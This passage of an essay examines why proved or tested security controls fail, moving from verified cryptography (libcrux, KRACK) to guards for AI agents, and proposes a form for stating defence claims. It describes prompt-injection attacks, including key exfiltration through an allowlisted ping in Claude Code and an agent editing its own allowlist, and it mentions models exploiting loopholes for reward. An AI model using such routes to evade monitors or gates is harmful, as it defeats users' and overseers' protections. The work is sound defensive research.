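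The thirteen also vary considerably in importance. One fault in key generation reduces the number of possible keys from 2^256 to 2^251, which Symbolic Software accepts is still too many to search by brute force. Another is a missing check for a malicious public key in hpke-rs. According to a separate RustSec (2026) advisory, this fault did not affect applications that use hpke-rs with libcrux.

Kobeissi is right about what Cryspen told its users. The 2025 description of ML-KEM did not limit its claim to particular modules, but in 2026 Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen had verified "many of their core modules". He also wrote that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program resists side channels, which greatly qualifies the claim of "secret independence". The status page had three "yes" entries for the module with the false lemma, but a note in the module's own file described a weaker check,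 and a build setting skipped its proofs by default. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again, but Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated check that turned on the skipped proofs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, puts the share of ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4%.

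Cryspen later published its own advisories for hpke-rs and, in *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026), credited Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs. He also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how they documented the boundary, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they stated what the proofs covered.

### Four ways a proved system fails

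A specification can be wrong, as with the rounding constant, and so can the rules that protect AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for the user's approval before running many shell commands. The list of commands that needed no approval included `ping`, which looks up an internet address. A hidden instruction made the agent put secret keys from the user's machine into the address, and the lookup sent them to the attacker. A verified monitor that enforced the same list without error would still have let the keys leak.

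A fault can also lie in code outside the proof, such as the counter in hpke-rs. In another case, Cryspen's AES-GCM function correctly returned an error for a corrupted message, but the unverified code around it discarded the error and crashed. Similarly, an agent can cause an effect that doesn't pass through the monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a model whose text output contains hidden control codes. When a command-line tool prints the text, the terminal executes the codes without a tool call for a monitor to check.

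Proof tools can have faults too. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust into F*, and the proofs are about the translation. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, tested this step with five small programs that he wrote for the purpose. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that three passed full verification despite a security gap:

- One program adds numbers that may grow too large. The translation halts the program in that case, as Rust's test builds do. Release builds continue with a wrong number, which the proof does not consider. The counter in hpke-rs wrapped round unnoticed because of the same difference.
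- In the second program, the code sets a bit that should be clear, and the next line tells the checker to assume that the bit is clear. The two facts contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker accepts every later claim.
- The third program rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, as the cipher ChaCha20 requires. The F* library does not define what a rotation computes, so the proof would also accept 15, 11, 7 and 6. The cipher's published test values would expose such a mistake immediately.

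The other two programs contain loops that hax translates in a way that makes proofs about them impossible. Both failed full verification, which Symbolic Software attributes to an unrelated limit of the solver. The danger is that projects tend to put such modules on the list that F* accepts unchecked, since a failed proof alone does not mislead anyone. Symbolic Software also found that hax works well on simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of steps, where it generates real proof obligations and F* rejects code that breaks them.

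Finally, an assumption about the environment can be false. libcrux uses a special processor instruction to speed up the hash function SHA-3. Some ARM processors lack it, and on those machines an unverified replacement received the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), this produced wrong hashes, wrong shared keys and invalid signatures. Similarly, checking an agent's commands against a list of those allowed to run without approval is reliable only if the agent can't change the list. Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own settings file, so an injected instruction could add harmful commands to that list.

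### KRACK and the Wi-Fi handshake

The best-known attack on a protocol that researchers had proved secure also relied on repeated nonces. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure, and for 14 years nobody found an attack on it. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to break the encryption that follows:

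1. The device receives the third message, installs the new key and sets its nonce counter to the starting value.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, which would confirm that the key has arrived.
3. The access point sends the third message again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
5. The device encrypts its next data with nonces it has already used.

The handshake proof had established that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. Both remain true during the attack, because the attacker never learns the key and does not need to impersonate either side. A separate proof showed that the encryption is secure as long as nonces do not repeat. The handshake proof did not rule out repeated nonces, because its model left out the moment when a device installs the key, and nobody had proved the handshake and encryption secure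 in combination.

Researchers later spent about 12 person-months building a model of the protocol in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The KRACK attack appears in the model without the countermeasures, but with them the researchers could prove that the keys stay secret.

### Hardness assumptions

Cryptographic proofs usually depend on a different kind of condition. They show that nobody can break a system efficiently if a certain mathematical problem is hard, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters also depends on an unproved assumption, that time-lock puzzles exist.

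Such a condition can turn out to be false. A digital signature usually covers a short fingerprint of a document, computed by a hash function, and the security proofs assume that nobody can find two documents with the same fingerprint. In 2004, researchers published such pairs for the hash function MD5. An attacker can have one document signed and attach the signature to the other. The theorem that signatures are secure if the assumption holds is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to trust signatures that use MD5.

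A verified implementation of MD5 would still compute MD5 correctly, but the algorithm protects less than people assumed. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also rests on unproved assumptions about the hardness of certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. So even a complete proof that libcrux matches the standards would not show that the algorithms are secure.

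### When a proved gate depends on a model

A trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. In ordinary systems, engineers try to keep it small and simple. Modern processors, for example, can mark a region of memory as data and then won't run anything in it as code, whatever an attacker has written there. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building the same protection on a mark that works only some of the time. A monitor that blocks 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can search for those.

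They point out that many agents have this problem because a language model is part of the trusted base. They give three reasons: the model's output is random, nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can use automated search to find inputs that defeat it. The last two would apply even to a deterministic model.

If a proved gate takes input from a model, the theorem about the gate still holds, but it doesn't cover everything the user cares about. The table shows four ways to combine proved gates and models.

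| What the model supplies | What still holds in every case | What now depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, as in Progent | No call outside the current rules takes effect | Whether the rules allow only what the user wants |
| The labels, as in *Sightline* | No call that breaks the label policy takes effect | Whether each label is right |
| The decision to trust outside text, as in the LLMbda tests | The secrecy guarantee | Whether the trusted text is hostile |
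| A screen that decides which calls the gate checks | Every call that reaches the gate obeys the rules | Every call that skips the gate |

A model can write the wrong policy even without an attack, because a request rarely states its own limits. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent only open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which needs different permissions. By then the agent has read the page, which may include text written by outsiders. If the system clears the agent's context and derives a new policy from the request alone, the page can't influence the policy, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the system keeps the context, any attacker's text on the page is present while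 the model writes the new policy.

The gate also has to receive actions in a form that its rules can describe. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't express "do not post a comment". Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Posting a comment sends a recognisable message, whatever clicks the agent used.

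When a developer combines a fixed rule with a model, the rule's guarantee holds only if every call still needs the rule's approval. Let F be the set of calls that the fixed rule allows, and M the set that the model approves. If a call needs both approvals, the system allows F ∩ M, which never includes a call outside F, even if an attacker controls the model completely. If either approval is enough, the system allows F ∪ M, and an attacker who controls the model can get any call through.

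Suppose the fixed rule lets the email assistant write only to company addresses. If a call needs approval from both the rule and the model, a hijacked model can block legitimate mail or approve a misleading message to a colleague, but it can't get the payroll file sent to an outsider. If either approval is enough, the hijacked model can get the file sent. The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested has this weakness, because one check can restore a call that another has blocked.

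Christodorescu and colleagues consider provable defences on a probabilistic trusted base "challenging—perhaps impossible". This is reasonable where the model can grant permission. Where it can only withhold permission, the model is outside the trusted base for the fixed rule, and the ordinary proof applies. The fixed rule then has to be strict enough to be useful without the model, which is difficult for an assistant whose users may ask for almost anything.

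They also ask what assumption a proof about agents could start from, and see no clear candidate for a system that relies on a model's judgement. Cryptographic proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve, and proofs about operating systems assume that attackers can't alter the hardware. The assumption that a model will recognise hostile text is precise enough to test, and tests show it is false. Ordinary code can, however, ensure that the model cannot change a particular list, so a proof could assume that.

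### The arithmetic of layers

Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks let only one in 10,000 past them both if their failures are independent. In general, the share of attacks that pass both filters is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The 1% measured for the second filter is its miss rate on all attacks, but the formula requires its miss rate on the attacks that get past the first filter. Until that rate is measured, the pair's miss rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the filters never miss the same attack, to 1%, if they miss exactly the same attacks.

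A small group of difficult attacks can cause a large error. In the invented example below, 1% of the test attacks look like ordinary office mail, and each of the two filters misses half of that group. Within each type of attack, the filters fail independently.

| Type of attack | Share of the test | Each filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like office mail | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| All others | 99% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
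| Whole test | 100% | about 1% | about 0.25% |

Each filter misses about 1% of attacks when tested separately. Together they miss about 0.25%, which is 25 times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two rates. An attacker who knows this writes only the office-style messages and gets a quarter of them through. If the attacker sends ten, each with an independent 25% chance, at least one gets through about 94% of the time.

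Multiplying two filters' miss rates saves little testing, because the second filter has to be tested on attacks that beat the first. If the first filter misses 1% of attacks, a developer needs about 30,000 attacks to find 300 that get through. If the second filter stops all 300, its miss rate on such attacks is below about 1% with 95% confidence, which supports a combined miss rate of about 0.01%. Testing the pair directly for the same result also takes about 30,000 attacks, so the developer saves only some runs of the second filter. The combined rate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

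Multiplying is also wrong for a filter combined with a proved gate, even if the filter's failures are unrelated to the gate's rule. Suppose 600 of 1,000 hostile emails are written to make the assistant send data to an outsider, and 400 to make it slant the summary. The filter misses 1% of each kind, so six and four reach the assistant. A gate that blocks all mail to outsiders stops the six but not the four. The total success rate is 0.4%, but an attacker who only wants to slant summaries succeeds 1% of the time, as if there were no gate.

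If a model writes the gate's rules, some of the six may get through as well. If the model wrongly permits outside addresses in 2% of tasks, multiplying 2% by six gives about 0.1 successful emails per 1,000. But if the model writes or updates the rules after reading the mail, its error rate on those six emails could be far above 2%, because they have already fooled one model.

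## How to label a control and state its evidence

When a developer puts a fixed rule and a learned filter in front of the same tool and calls the pair "secure" or "provable", a reader can't tell which part of the claim holds for every call and which part only reports test results.

### A form for the claim

Eight entries are enough for most claims. The table shows them for a monitor that lets the email assistant write only to addresses on a company list.

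| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The statement that holds | The send tool never mails an unlisted address |
| Attack class | The attacks covered, by cause or effect | Every attack whose goal is an email from the assistant to an unlisted address |
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe | He wants payroll data, knows the rule, can send the user any email and sees only the replies he receives |
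| Form of claim | All cases, at least a stated probability, or k of n trials | All cases |
| Source of the guarantee | A proof, a rule in code or a test | Code compares every recipient with the list before the tool runs; nobody has machine-checked the code |
| Trusted parts | Whatever must work correctly | The list, the code that reads the recipient fields, the mail server |
| Exclusions | Related attacks that the control does not stop | Misleading mail to colleagues; data that leaves through another tool |
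| Cost to legitimate use | What users lose | Users must write to outside accountants themselves |

The attack class needs the most care. "All prompt injections" would be wrong here, because an injection that only slants a summary never reaches the send tool. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue that injections vary too much to treat as one kind of attack. They sort them by nine properties, including whether the system trusts the source, whether the attacker splits the instruction across several inputs, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it changes the agent's memory. Each property has two values, giving 512 combinations. They found that the nine benchmarks they examined together leave 13% of the possible pairs of values untested.

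Some exclusions are easy to miss. Chang and colleagues point out that a system that tracks data sources can stop an untrusted document from triggering a sensitive action but still let the document plant a rule in the agent's long-term memory, an attack that has worked on ChatGPT. The exclusions should include this attack unless another control checks what enters the memory.

The trusted parts include any model whose output the guarantee depends on, such as a language model that maintains the address list. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that such a model may evade a policy even without an attacker, because models tend to exploit loopholes to earn a reward.

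The usual measure for the cost entry is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. The entry should also include the number of approvals that users have to give, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counts.

Amer and colleagues, in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask for most of the same entries, plus one for the people who can respond when someone challenges an assumption. A company that runs the control should add that entry. Amer and colleagues also recommend writing a ban on a meaning or an effect, such as "no harmful advice", as a tolerated error rate, and stating the kind of use and the adversary it applies to.

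### Extra entries for test results

A test result needs more entries, because the same control can do well or badly depending on the attacker:

- **Trials and confidence interval.** *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack, with all its rounds, as one trial. Variants of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the entry should give the number of scenarios as well as the number of attempts.
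- **What counted as success.** An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that attack success rates differed between two scoring methods for this reason.
- **The attacker's knowledge.** The entry should state whether the attacker knew about the control, had a copy of it, or could see its scores.
- **The attacker's budget.** In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the budgets of two attack methods reversed their ranking. The budget includes calls to helper models, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) works out a cost in dollars per attempt.
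- **Number of attempts.** *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks for the success rate per attempt and over all attempts, and for what the testers did when an attack succeeded early. It also asks how varied the attempts were, since near-copies of one attack test less than separate ideas do.
- **The result without the control.** Chang and colleagues ran 40 AgentDojo workspace cases on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. Any control would have scored 0% on those cases.
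- **Test date and versions.** Both the attacks and the model behind the control change, so an undated result may describe a system that no longer exists.

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the problem to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison. Likewise, the success rate of a single attempt is not comparable with the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

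### Which verbs the evidence allows

A reader who skips the form will still read the verb in the abstract, so the verb has to match the evidence.

| Verb | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates | A proof that no attack in the named class can succeed by any route | Parameterised queries eliminate attacks in which an input value changes the command's structure |
| Prevents | A proof, or a rule in code that checks every case, that a named event cannot happen at a named point | The monitor prevents the send tool from mailing unlisted addresses |
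| Bounds | A proof of a numerical limit under stated assumptions | The threshold bounds false alarms at 1% for mail from the same source as the calibration mail |
| Reduces | A test with and without the control, with a difference too large to be chance | The gate reduced successful attacks from 25 to 3 in 576 runs |
| Detects | A measured catch rate, with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold | The classifier detected 90 of 100 test attacks and flagged 3 of 1,000 harmless messages |

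"Eliminates" applies to a whole system, while "prevents" applies to one point in it. The monitor prevents mail to outsiders but does not eliminate data theft, because a browser that loads an image link can send out the same data. Narisetty and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that a defence that is increasingly likely to fail as attackers repeat their attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them".

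A proof supports a claim in the present tense ("no input changes the command"), while a test supports only a claim in the past tense ("no attack succeeded in 300 trials"). "Provably" needs a specific property after it, as in "provably never mails an unlisted address". "Deterministic" describes how a control behaves and is not evidence that it works.

### The 2019 rules for image classifiers

Most of these entries have precedents in research on image classifiers. Weak tests had made many broken defences look strong, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provided a checklist for evaluating defences. Its central requirement was a precise threat model covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

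Their reason was that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. "Our classifier is robust" is either impossible to refute or, if the attacker has no limits, trivially false, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. A single counterexample would refute "no change of size 1.5 or less alters the label of these images".

A precise threat model also protects the defender. If a paper claims robustness only to changes of up to 1.5 on one measure of size, an attack that makes a different kind of change is useful research but does not break the defence.

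In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by sending queries. They also ask defenders to test their own defences with attacks designed for them, report accuracy on ordinary inputs and publish their code. If later attacks cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, other papers should quote 80%.

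These rules have held up well. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested language-model defences and found the same weakness in the original evaluations. The checklist fits agents less well because it concerns single models, and so has no entry for trusted parts such as data labels or address lists. It also advises against limiting the attacker's computation, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. That is right for an attacker with a copy of the model, but not for one who has to send every attempt to a live mailbox.

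Carlini and colleagues warned that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their list. The same is true of the form above, which records a claim and its evidence but does not ensure that the tests are good.

### Yin's six levels

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) proposes a shorter label, a level from L0 to L5 that depends on where a control's verdict comes from.

| Level | Source of the verdict | Yin's examples |
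|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own judgement | Prompt hardening |
| L1 | Rules that a designer wrote | Keyword filter, tool allowlist |
| L2 | Objective records or facts | Learned classifier (Llama Guard), citation check |
| L3 | A decidable system that covers one property | Information-flow control, schema sandbox |
| L4 | A decidable system that covers a whole domain | Formal verification of smart contracts |
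| L5 | A complete check of everything | None, because Yin considers it impossible |

Yin tested two pairs of controls on a simple agent that used the model DeepSeek-chat. The tests used 20 legitimate scenarios and 30 hostile ones, and each hostile scenario had 12 attack variants, which made 360 attacks per set-up. An attack counted as successful only if it had a real effect, such as a new entry in the transfer ledger.

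One pair combined a confirmation gate with a schema sandbox. The gate lets a high-risk tool run only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and the sandbox checks a tool call's arguments against fixed patterns and lists of permitted recipients. The other pair combined prompt hardening, which tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content, with a keyword filter. Yin also tested each control separately and let an attacker rewrite failed attacks over several rounds.

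| Control | Level | Success rate, fixed attacks | Scenarios broken by adaptive attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | – | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt hardening | L0 | 0% | 0% (7 rounds) | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | L1 | 20.0% | 83.3% (7 rounds) | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | L1/L2 | 0% | 0% (7 rounds) | 20 of 20 |
| Schema sandbox | L3 | 6.7% | 30.0% (7 rounds) | 20 of 20 |
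| Gate and sandbox | – | 0% | 0% (3 rounds) | 20 of 20 |
| Hardening and filter | – | 0% | 0% (3 rounds) | 0 of 20 |

No attack succeeded against either pair, but one completed every legitimate task and the other completed none. A report that gave only the attack success rate would make them look equally good.

The two zeros also have different causes. With the hardened prompt, the model still proposed the attacker's tool call in 23.3% of attacks, but it mostly left the arguments empty, so nothing happened. The gate relies on a record that the model cannot write. Yin therefore expected the hardened pair's zero to change with the model and the setting. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the pair let through 1.9% of attacks, compared with 0.5% for the gate and sandbox and 4.3% without any control. The pair also completed 87.7% of those tasks, about as many as the unprotected agent, so its failure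 on every legitimate task was specific to Yin's own test.

Yin also uses the levels to predict how controls fail. An L0 control should fail when the model complies with an injection, and an L3 control should hold within its domain "by construction". In Yin's data, however, the L0 control did better than the L3 control. The schema sandbox, rated L3, let through 6.7% of the fixed attacks, and adaptive attackers broke it in 20% of scenarios after three rounds and 30% after seven. Prompt hardening, rated L0, never let an attack through in this test, even when Yin specifically tried to break it.

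Yin explains that the attacks on the sandbox used calls that the schema permits, so they fall outside the domain of the sandbox's guarantee. This explanation is consistent, and no proof failed, but the level does not tell a buyer how many attacks fall inside the domain. Unless the designer described the domain beforehand, anyone can say after a leak that the attack was outside it.

All three attacks that succeeded against the gate on AgentDojo changed the user's password. The gate treated password changes as high-risk, but it checked only recipient fields, which a password change does not have. It also looked for email recipients in fields with names such as `recipient` and `to`, while AgentDojo's email tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the check never ran on email. Yin reports both gaps, but they do not affect the level, because Yin's levels describe what supports a result and do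 not predict the result.

The order of the levels can also mislead. Yin rates a learned classifier at L2 and a tool allowlist at L1, although the allowlist holds for every call it checks and the classifier's accuracy holds only for messages like those in its tests.

The evidence for the scheme is thin. Yin is the only author and wrote the controls, the scenarios and eight of the 12 attack variants. The independent raters were all language models. Two of them gave the same level to 20 of 22 security controls, but under earlier versions of the rules the models agreed with Yin's ratings only 50% to 61% of the time. Yin accepts that agreement between raters shows the categories are usable but doesn't show they are right. Yin also reports that all ten predictions were correct, but the evidence for four of them comes only from abstracts.

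### Refusals that the model would have made anyway

A guard can also get credit for the model's refusals. When a system with a guard refuses a harmful request, either the guard blocked it or the model behind the guard declined to answer, and papers usually report the total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This is easy for anyone who runs the guard, because a block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. They counted exact copies of that message as blocks and had a language model judge which of the other answers were refusals.

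WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, was tested in front of two open models with 100 harmful requests in each setting. In two of the settings, the attacker had disguised the requests, for example as code to complete.

| What the guard reads | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
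| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot occur in a deployed system, because the attacker sends only the disguised version. It occurs when the test software mistakenly gives the guard the benchmark's original request. Zhang and colleagues read the code of several other test systems and found that this mistake would be easy to make, but they could point to an inflated result only in their own tests.

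Even the share of attacks that the guard blocked overstates its effect. On attacks as sent, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests in 100, but the attack success rate was only 9 to 20 percentage points lower than for the unguarded model, because many of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. The form therefore includes the result without the control.

The label for a text-only guard should list image content under exclusions. When Zhang and colleagues put the requests in images, one model gave 91 refusals in 100 with a text-only guard and 100 with a guard that also reads images. The text-only guard produced none of the 91 refusals, while the other guard produced 99 of the 100. On a second model, which answers such requests more readily, the success rate was 60% without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images. The text-only guards also passed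 every harmless image, but only because they never receive images.

### Five claims rewritten

The "before" sentences below are invented examples of common overclaims.

#### A classifier

Before: "Our detector eliminates prompt injection, with a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo."

After: "In 40 AgentDojo workspace cases that other researchers rewrote in 2026, attacks succeeded in 3 with the detector (95% interval 3% to 20%) and in 7 without it. The agent completed 16 of the 40 user tasks with the detector on. Nobody adapted the attacks to the detector."

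The figures come from Chang and colleagues' test of a detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model. After no attack succeeded on the original cases, they had a model rewrite them so that the hidden instruction was conditional, related to the user's topic, and aimed at changing content instead of the choice of tool. The new sentence leaves out even the word "reduces" because the difference could be due to chance. In the best case for the detector, its 3 failures were all among the 7 cases where attacks succeeded without it, so it helped in four cases and hurt in none. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight.

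#### A smoothing certificate

Before: "Our jailbreak detector is provably robust."

After: "For each of 50 harmful requests, we have 99% confidence that the detector still flags the request if an attacker replaces no more than a stated number of tokens. This limit averages 2.02 tokens across the 50 requests. The certificate does not cover rewording or requests outside this set. We have no independent estimate of the false-alarm rate."

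Chen, Wei and colleagues obtained these results for a detector built on GPT-4o. Each certificate covers only its own request, so the list of requests belongs in the claim.

#### An information-flow planner

Before: "Our planner makes agents immune to prompt injection by design."

The revised label is "If the data labels are correct and every tool call goes through the policy check, no call that breaks the policy takes effect, whatever an outsider writes. The guarantee does not cover false statements in the text the user reads. In the 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases, attacks succeeded in 1 with the planner and in 7 without it, and the agent completed 11 of the 40 user tasks."

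The test results are for CaMeL. The one successful attack does not contradict the guarantee unless it involved a forbidden call, and these attacks were designed to change content. The agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks.

#### An approval gate

Before: "A human approves every risky action, so attackers cannot hijack the agent."

The revised label reads, "The email, transfer and file-deletion tools run only if the platform has recorded the user's approval of that exact call, including every recipient. This requirement does not cover other tools, such as the password-change tool. We have not measured how often users approve hostile calls."

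Each part of the new wording addresses a known failure. In Dongol's model, approving the tool instead of the exact call lets an injected message go out first. Yin's gate missed password changes and some recipient fields. A later version stored approved recipients, and the list carried over between test cases. The benchmark's own trial runs filled it with the attackers' targets, so the gate approved them. Yin found the mistake and repeated the test. The stored approvals are therefore among the trusted parts.

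Amer and colleagues add that responsible oversight requires an approver who has the information, time and authority to refuse, not just an approval step.

#### A verified library

Before: "Our cryptographic library is formally verified."

The revised label reads, "For version 1.2 of the modules on the attached list, the proof checker F* has confirmed that, for every input, the code never crashes and computes what the specification describes. The proofs assume that the specification, the translation from Rust to F* and the compiler are correct. They do not cover the code that calls these modules."

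The list would have exposed the modules in libcrux whose proofs F* accepted without checking. The second sentence covers the wrong rounding constant in the specification, and the third covers the counter that made nonces repeat. Garby and colleagues call their guarantee "termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference". The name is clumsy but a good model for a label, because both adjectives qualify the claim.

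### Do careful labels undersell useful controls?

A developer might object that a long list of exclusions makes a useful filter look weak. The research literature may already treat defences harshly. Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang suggests that the gap exists partly because readers treat a defence as a claim about every attack, while an attack paper needs only one success.

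A narrow claim reduces this disadvantage. If a developer claims that a filter cut one kind of attack from one measured rate to another, a new attack of a different kind does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues' rule about threat models has the same effect.

The form can also make a probabilistic control look better than a control with a proof. In Chang and colleagues' rewritten cases, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let 3 of 40 attacks succeed while the agent completed 36 of 40 tasks. CaMeL let 1 attack succeed, and the agent completed 11 tasks. A buyer needs the cost entry to see that PromptArmor may well be the better choice for an assistant that handles routine mail and cannot do much damage.

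Careful wording need not weaken a strong test result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that improved its attacks over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result supports the impressive claim "no leaks in 15,000 adaptive attacks", but "eliminates leaks" would need a proof.

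A company that writes "reduced from 7 to 3 in 40 cases" may lose customers to a competitor that writes "eliminates". Careful labels help most when journals, buyers or regulators require everyone to use the same form.

### Can a narrow proof look stronger than it is?

The opposite worry is that the form favours proofs, because "all cases" sounds better than "3 of 40". "All cases" can be true of a keyword filter that blocks one exact phrase, although the filter stops almost no determined attackers. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the estimated robustness of the best defences without proofs was often orders of magnitude greater than any robustness researchers could prove. Their later experience with broken defences is a reason to distrust such estimates, but a small certified radius is not automatically better than a large measured improvement.

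The label of every control that has a proof should state both the property proved and a measured result for the wider class of attacks that the user cares about. Yin's gate and sandbox show why both are needed. Together they cut successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where a short list covers nearly all legitimate payees, but made no detectable difference in the other three environments.

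| AgentDojo environment | Attack success without controls | With gate and sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Travel | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Workspace | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Slack | 7.9% | 8.8% |

A label should give the two results separately, because a single score or level would hide either the proof or the remaining attacks. For a keyword filter, the first result would be that no message containing a listed phrase gets through. The second, for Yin's version, would be that 20% of the fixed attacks succeeded and that adaptive attackers broke 83% of the scenarios within seven rounds.
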